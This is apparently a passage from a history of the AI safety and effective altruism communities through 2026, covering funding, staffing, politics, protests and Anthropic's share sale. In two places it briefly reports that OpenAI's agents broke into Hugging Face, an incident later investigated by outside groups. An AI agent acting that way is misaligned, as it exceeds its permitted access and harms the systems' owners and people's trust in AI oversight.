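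In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, argues that Coxon belonged to effective altruism circles before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and was not a programmer suddenly alarmed by his work. Goertzel says Coxon timed his resignation and had friends help spread the news. If so, the press told the story badly, and Coxon is better seen as a long-convinced critic. But Goertzel also writes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon gave up shares he would have received two months later, which would be odd if the resignation were a stunt.

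A better example of concealment may be Humans First, a campaign that speaks for Trump's supporters. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces the campaign's origins partly to effective altruists, and reports that some of Trump's allies wonder whether it is "astroturf", a group with wealthy backers that poses as a popular movement. Voters have good reason to ask who started such a group. But Bannon's opinion is his own, and he had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier.

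People in the movement did plan, share donors and prepare to use events, as trade unions and gun owners' groups also do. But the conspiracy theory can't explain why those events happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported it, although its president was then the best-known donor to the movement's opponents. Altman and Musk both endorsed a slower pace, and neither takes direction from effective altruists. By March, months before the petition, more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. The people accused of conspiring also could not agree on a bill, and when Anthropic's draft leaked in October, safety advocates were among its angriest critics.

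### How the movement replied

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about charity inspired much of effective altruism, answered the Pentagon on 20 October in an essay in his newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). The essay describes tens of thousands of people who give to charities that careful research has found to work. He writes that they have directed $1.4 billion through the evaluator GiveWell to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. He contrasts this record with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also cites *The Economist*, which had just put effective altruism on its cover, as finding that most people who know the movement's principles support them.

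Effective altruists' record on charity is a good answer to the accusation that they care more about shrimp than families. It does not address the question Politico raised in 2023, which was whether a few donors should have so much influence over how a government thinks about AI. Support among people who already know the movement's principles is also little help to the movement when most voters first heard of it from its opponents.

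Anthropic's leaders kept their distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother Dario has repeatedly denied being a member of the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to shape Claude's character, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". The company was preparing to sell shares and still had cases against the Pentagon in court, so it had little to gain by defending a movement the president's allies had singled out. The denials did not protect the company. According to Curi and Caputo, Anthropic's staff had asked months earlier about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, but White House officials advised against it, and one explained that "Dario's a little too weird".

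## How the older communities' influence and agenda changed

In mid-2023 an effective altruist warned on the movement's main online forum that the older AI safety communities might be at their peak and could lose their influence quickly. Until then, almost anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI takeover had ended up on the rationalists' websites or at effective altruist conferences. Now governments, journalists and famous scientists were taking up the subject, with authority and legal powers that the older communities lacked.

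Insiders could guard the field against the newcomers, carry on as before, or help the newcomers and guide them towards work on existential risk. One writer wanted them to help, even if their own research suffered. Early help would matter most, because a new laboratory's first research plan is easier to influence than one it has followed for years. A sympathetic reader doubted that "guide" was the right word, and expected insiders to be one of several groups with influence.

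Events have since tested three of the post's predictions: that the older communities would lose influence relative to the newcomers, that the newcomers would largely keep going in the direction they started, and that insiders would do too little to help unless someone pushed them.

### Staff and funding since 2022

About 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022, roughly 300 of them on technical research and the rest on policy, advocacy and similar work. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, according to *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's estimates. The figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

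Technical staff had doubled in three years, while non-technical staff had grown fivefold. A more thorough search for organisations in 2025 may explain part of this fivefold rise. *Field Building Analysis* puts non-technical growth at about 30% a year, and at that rate 100 people would have become only 220 in three years. But the number of researchers who list AI governance as a field on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period, so much of the growth was probably real.

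The 2025 total comes from a list of 115 organisations. The list has 75 people at the British institute, 50 at the EU's AI Office and 10 at the American center. These three bodies did not exist in 2022 and account for about a fifth of the increase. Most of the new jobs were at non-profits, universities and companies.

The list probably understates how many outsiders had joined the field. One academic complained that it left out many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety without using the label. It also listed only 10 people at the academic's own centre, which had about 18 technical researchers. But a member of a Cambridge centre thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff should have been counted. These errors partly cancel out in the total, but many of the missing people had no tie to the older communities, so those communities' share of the field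 was smaller than the list suggests.

The field also remained small compared with the industry it was trying to make safe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

In 2017 the whole field spent about $9 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. By 2024 philanthropists were giving between $110 million and $130 million a year. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million that year, less than a tenth as much. Britain's taskforce had started in 2023 with £100 million, or about $125 million, which would match the world's donors if spent in one year and come to about half their giving if spread over two. Britain, unlike the United States, had therefore become a funder on the scale of the whole philanthropic sector. Its money also paid for a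 government team that tests models before their release, which donors could not easily buy.

Private giving has grown since then. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34 million in grants in 2025, about 86% of it for AI. The research organisation FAR.AI announced commitments of over $30 million (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Its supporters include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as Schmidt Sciences, which does not come from the older communities. Hashim and Irwin observed that political committees that favour AI safety became "a major funding force" in the 2026 elections.

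More donors could reduce the field's dependence on one foundation, Open Philanthropy. In early 2024 an effective altruist held more than 25 conversations with people in the field, mostly senior managers and researchers, about what the field lacked. Many of them worried about this dependence, which the collapse of Bankman-Fried's fund had made worse. The interviewer suggested that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as another $1 billion for Open Philanthropy.

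A sceptic replied that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy chose its grants badly. The interviewer answered that if the movement has $20 billion to give away and a second opinion improves its decisions by 10%, the improvement is worth $2 billion, twice what the new foundation has. The sceptic still thought 10% was a lot to expect from a foundation that would spend only part of its $1 billion each year. But even excellent grantmakers have blind spots, and a researcher may have to leave the field if the only large donor turns them down.

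### Did the older communities lose influence?

The older communities lost most of their control over the discussion of catastrophic AI risk but gained influence over events. In 2022 they dominated that discussion, but few officials followed it. By 2026 the American government was holding back some AI models, and the older communities were among many groups trying to influence which models it held back and why.

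Most leaders of the new public bodies came from outside the older communities. Hogarth was an investor, Bengio was an academic, and the chairman of Trump's Super Intelligence Force is the director of national intelligence. Christiano, head of AI safety at the American institute under Biden, was the main exception. People from the older communities had more success in less senior roles, as congressional fellows, advisers and partners of the British taskforce.

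Reporters and ministers have also tended to consult scientists and company heads. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis before he presented his Manchester Compact, and did not mention MIRI or a forum. Amodei was part of the small circle that worked on AI risk with Karnofsky and Christiano before 2023, and if he still belongs to the older communities, they have more access to power than ever before. But his critics in the safety field believe he is now mainly the head of a company, in which case much of that access belongs to Anthropic.

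Outsiders have noticed the communities' gains in influence more than their losses. Venkatesh Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly 20 years, used to consider them mostly harmless, but in *EA Safety* (2026) he wrote that they had become "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) accepts that the communities became powerful but argues that their influence worked against their own aims. In his account, they inspired the founders of the companies they now fear by insisting that superintelligence was possible and would be immensely powerful, and their conferences let those companies recruit from 2015 onwards. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether publicity about the danger might speed up AI development. He writes that both thought it quite possible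 and that neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh this harm. He expected lobbying to have the same effect on governments, because a United States convinced that AI would decide the future would build it for military use.

The history is largely accurate, as the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI shows, but nobody knows how much later powerful AI would have arrived without it. Google and others were already investing heavily in neural networks. His prediction about governments has come partly true. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. But the same administration kept two of those models from the public, and by December 2026 Congress had three bills before it that would let officials block dangerous models.

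The forum post was right that newcomers' first choices would last, at least the technical ones. The computing threshold in Biden's executive order outlasted the order because lawmakers reused it in SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Britain's institute has changed its name but still tests for risks from biological weapons and loss of control. Political priorities were much easier to change, and the summits' focus moved from catastrophic harm to access and investment in 27 months.

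Insiders also helped newcomers more than the writer had feared. Within weeks of Hogarth's appointment, they were circulating his request for researchers, and the Horizon fellowship was already placing people in Congress. They paid less attention to some of the writer's smaller advice, such as to stop using the term "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, because it puts outsiders off. Hubinger was still giving the public such an estimate in September 2026.

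### From theory to testing and publicity

AI safety work has changed since MIRI's early years. One writer sorted events in the field's history by subject and found that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events between 2005 and 2013 to 6% between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. The technical work also became concentrated around a few organisations, of which Anthropic had the most connections.

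Early researchers mostly had to theorise because they had no capable system to experiment on. Once such systems existed, donors and students could see results within months, and the experimental approach of Christiano and Amodei prevailed. But success with chatbots does not refute Yudkowsky, because he never expected findings from weak systems to apply reliably to strong ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but became so successful that it stopped counting as safety work. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Christiano and Amodei were among those who developed it, as a step towards systems that do what people want. The number of papers mentioning it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became an ordinary part of making a chatbot. It is probably the older communities' largest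 contribution to everyday AI. It also helped turn language models into a product people would pay for, which supports Landau-Taylor's complaint.

Policy work also grew quickly. By one estimate, grants for AI governance rose from about $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Some of the people doing this work were new, while others moved from other subjects, as happened when Rethink Priorities started its AI policy institute.

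Of the older groups, MIRI changed the most sharply. It had treated public persuasion as a distraction for most of its existence, but at the start of 2024 it announced that it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time and would put policy and public communication first. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Seven months later Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, though that one meeting may not explain his decision. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the other early center for work on the subject, closed in 2024.

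Many of the people interviewed in early 2024 called communications the biggest problem for both AI safety and effective altruism. They thought effective altruism was losing its messaging battle, and that AI safety might lose its own to a well-funded technology lobby and to critics on the left who called it science fiction. Transformer describes a survey of 17 AI safety experts from about the same time, whose most common complaints about their own community were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Academic studies had also found the community insular.

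The interviews also raised doubts about whether the community was working on the right problems. It might be focusing too much on misaligned AI and too little on misuse, or on the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. Very few people were working on the questions that would remain if alignment succeeded, such as who should control the systems. The most popular of these questions was whether AI systems might be conscious, though the interviewer did not think it was the most urgent.

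Concentration of power is difficult to work on. One reader argued that most attempts to spread power more widely would also spread dangerous technology. For example, letting anyone download a model makes it harder for one company to monopolise, but it also makes it difficult to keep the model from terrorists.

By then, the neglect of AI risk was a weaker reason to enter the field. Effective altruists look for problems that few others are working on, because the first few people on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. When only a few dozen people worked on AI risk, this was a reason to choose it over almost anything else. The interviewer found that it had become harder to identify projects that everyone had overlooked. Most members still moved towards AI, because they had come to expect powerful systems much sooner. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, announced in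 March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It also moved into publicity, and one of its videos about AI reached seven million views.

Newcomers also took over some of the vocabulary. Landau-Taylor says that people with smaller concerns than extinction began to call their work "AI safety", so the original group switched to "AI alignment" and then lost that name too. Yudkowsky proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which did not catch on. As a result, a donor or minister who now funds "AI safety" may be paying for work that its first advocates would not recognise.

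### Should AI safety separate from effective altruism?

AI safety largely developed within the effective altruism movement, whereas global health charities and animal welfare groups existed long before the movement, and most have nothing to do with it. In a 2023 discussion on the movement's forum, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, the opening post suggested that AI safety should instead grow among machine learning researchers, while effective altruism should grow in other causes and as a general approach to doing good.

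Supporters of separating AI safety from effective altruism thought it would help both. One had met someone at a London conference in 2023 who had taken a course on AI safety before learning that effective altruists discussed it. Such people might have joined sooner if the field had had its own name and events. Other supporters thought effective altruism's ideas were too new to survive if the movement came to serve a single cause. The 2024 interviews gave some evidence for recruiting separately, because talking directly about AI safety was already attracting more people than talking about effective altruism. The attacks of 2026 added another reason, because critics might have found it harder to use effective altruists' concern for shrimp against a separate field.

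Members who had come to help the global poor were the most uneasy. One participant in the discussion had heard them say at conferences that they weren't sure the movement was still for them. Those who tired of conversations about AI could easily leave, because they could find colleagues in global health almost anywhere. Effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, equal to less than 1% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide. Alignment researchers had few other places to go in 2023. The global health members were therefore likely to leave first, which would make the movement even more focused on AI.

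One member who worked on global health asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending. The organisers expected about 10% of participants to focus on global health and development, and planned to give the subject about 15% of the programme. The member estimated that 100 to 150 such participants would attend and decided to apply, but would have hesitated at half that number.

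Another participant described how the shift could reinforce itself. Visitors who find the forum full of posts on AI conclude that the movement is about AI. Jobseekers see where the grants go and switch to AI out of need rather than conviction. Local organisers then recruit more people with technical degrees, most of whom are men. The participant also feared that the movement would lose the measurable results that had given it credibility, since nobody can count the catastrophes a safety organisation has prevented in the way a charity can estimate the lives saved by its malaria nets.

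Funding had begun to shift the same way. In April 2023 GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expected its income from Open Philanthropy to fall from $251 million that year to $71 million in 2025. Other donors made up part of this, giving GiveWell a record $310 million in a single year. Causes closer to AI could also lose out. In the 2024 interviews, total philanthropic funding for nuclear security was estimated at perhaps $30 million a year, about a quarter of what AI safety received. One reader of the summary complained that all but three of its points were about AI.

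Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the harsher accusation that a movement founded to help distant strangers increasingly spends its money on its own members. Its example is that Manifund, a funding platform, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda Research and been convicted over the FTX fraud. The hire caused an uproar and was hard to defend to a movement still affected by that scandal. But paying insiders is to some extent unavoidable in AI safety, because the movement trained much of the workforce, and GiveWell's record year shows that many members' donations still go to strangers.

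Others wanted the causes to stay together. One participant compared the movement to a university, which remains useful after its students graduate. On this view, effective altruism will still be relevant if AI safety leaves, because new people will still want help deciding what to work on. Another thought a split would waste the overlaps between causes. For example, AI that serves human wishes perfectly could still be terrible for farm animals, and people who work on animal welfare are well placed to point this out.

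William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement should take on everything needed for the transition to a world with AGI to go well. He rejected both letting the movement gradually wind down and returning it to malaria nets and farm animals. His agenda includes AI welfare, the character that developers give AI systems, persuasion by AI, and the concentration of human power. The proposal gives effective altruists neglected work that governments and machine learning departments are unlikely to do. It offers less to members who joined to fight malaria, because almost all the new subjects involve AI.

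No one formally decided how AI safety and effective altruism should relate. AI safety gained its own conferences, donors and political committees, and so became less dependent on effective altruism. Meanwhile, effective altruism's largest foundation and its careers charity kept moving towards AI, which made the movement more dependent on AI safety.

### Working with the companies or campaigning against them

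People who fear catastrophic AI risk have long disagreed about whether to work for the leading AI companies, and by 2026 the disagreement was public and bitter. Some think careful people should take these jobs because less careful people will otherwise. Others think every talented recruit helps a company develop AI faster and makes it look responsible.

Joe Carlsmith chose to join Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, on questions such as when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and discusses whether people worried about AI safety should work at such companies at all. Someone who thinks that a model's character will affect millions of conversations, and perhaps its successors' behaviour, has a reason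 to want that job. A critic objected to his accepting shares in the company, which give even an honest employee a financial reason to judge its models safe.

Anthropic's ties to the older communities extended beyond one employee to its governance and investors. In 2025 the trust that helps choose its board included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of a charity that GiveWell funds. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's most important donors, were early investors in the company.

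PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, took the opposite approach. It organises protests and wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful models. Its numbers have been small. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, and Soares of MIRI both spoke.

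On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Any movement that tells people they may all die runs some risk of attracting someone who decides that violence is justified, although climate campaigners have given similar warnings for decades with few such attacks. The professional organisations were already cautious. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words.

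Transformer used these events to argue for a much broader movement. It said most people will not march against a hypothetical superintelligence but might march for their jobs, their children or their town's water supply. Alex McCoy, who leads Humans First's work with the left, said such worries all stem from a small group of billionaires having too much power and no restraints. He warned that Congress would legislate without safety advocates if they stayed out of ordinary politics.

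Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, gave two reasons against this. A movement that takes up every complaint about AI may drop the issue of extinction when it has to compromise, because a moratorium on data centres is easier to explain than a test for deceptive models. A clumsy campaign could also damage what he considers the field's main assets: its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's general support for regulation.

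The coalition had begun to form by March 2026, when the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders joined PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Leicht's first fear had not come true by December. The three main bills in Congress all deal with catastrophic harm from frontier models, even though a 2025 poll that Transformer cites put existential risk last among the public's worries about AI. But none of the bills has become law, and negotiators usually make their compromises near the end.

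The quarrel over the companies peaked when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters that day and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. In 2023 the center had counted Dario Amodei among the most valuable signatories of its statement on extinction.

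Over 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They included Soares and Tegmark, as well as Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories disagree on almost everything else. Their disagreements make the list impressive but hard to interpret. Soares thinks Anthropic is too reckless, while Verdon has long opposed the regulation that Soares wants.

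The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic changed the pause promise in February 2026. This is the most serious charge, because a promise to pause alone is useful only if a company keeps it when its competitors do not pause. The lobbying charge is partly fair. Anthropic's leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but the company had also endorsed SB 53 when much of the industry opposed such laws.

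Steven Adler of Guidelight told Fortune that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely to get everyone killed (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety", in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and its competitors have to copy it. Other companies did adopt safety frameworks like Anthropic's, which is some evidence for this. But a leader that weakens its promises can also give its competitors an excuse to do the same.

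On the day of the share sale, Connor Williams extended the accusation from Anthropic to effective altruism, the movement that had supplied many of its early staff. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The second charge is aimed at people who think conscious machines might deserve to inherit the world. Some people do hold that view, but it does not describe the older communities as a whole, since MIRI and PauseAI want to stop superintelligence altogether.

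The financial part of the charge is harder to dismiss. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares. The Next Web pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies being examined. Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. A donor who held only Anthropic shares would have lost around two fifths of their wealth, and a damning safety report could cause a similar loss.

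Donors can reduce this problem by selling their shares early or by promising several years of grants in advance. Refusing the money would leave much of the field with few ways to pay staff, and the companies would have fewer outside critics.

A few weeks before the sale, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, had considered both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He credits the company with bold and costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate. He thinks people's verdicts on Anthropic depend on how hard they expect alignment to be. A company like Anthropic could plausibly solve alignment if that mainly takes competence and care, but if the problem is much harder, being the most careful company in the race will not be enough. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, MIRI and Open Philanthropy had already disagreed about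 how hard alignment would be.
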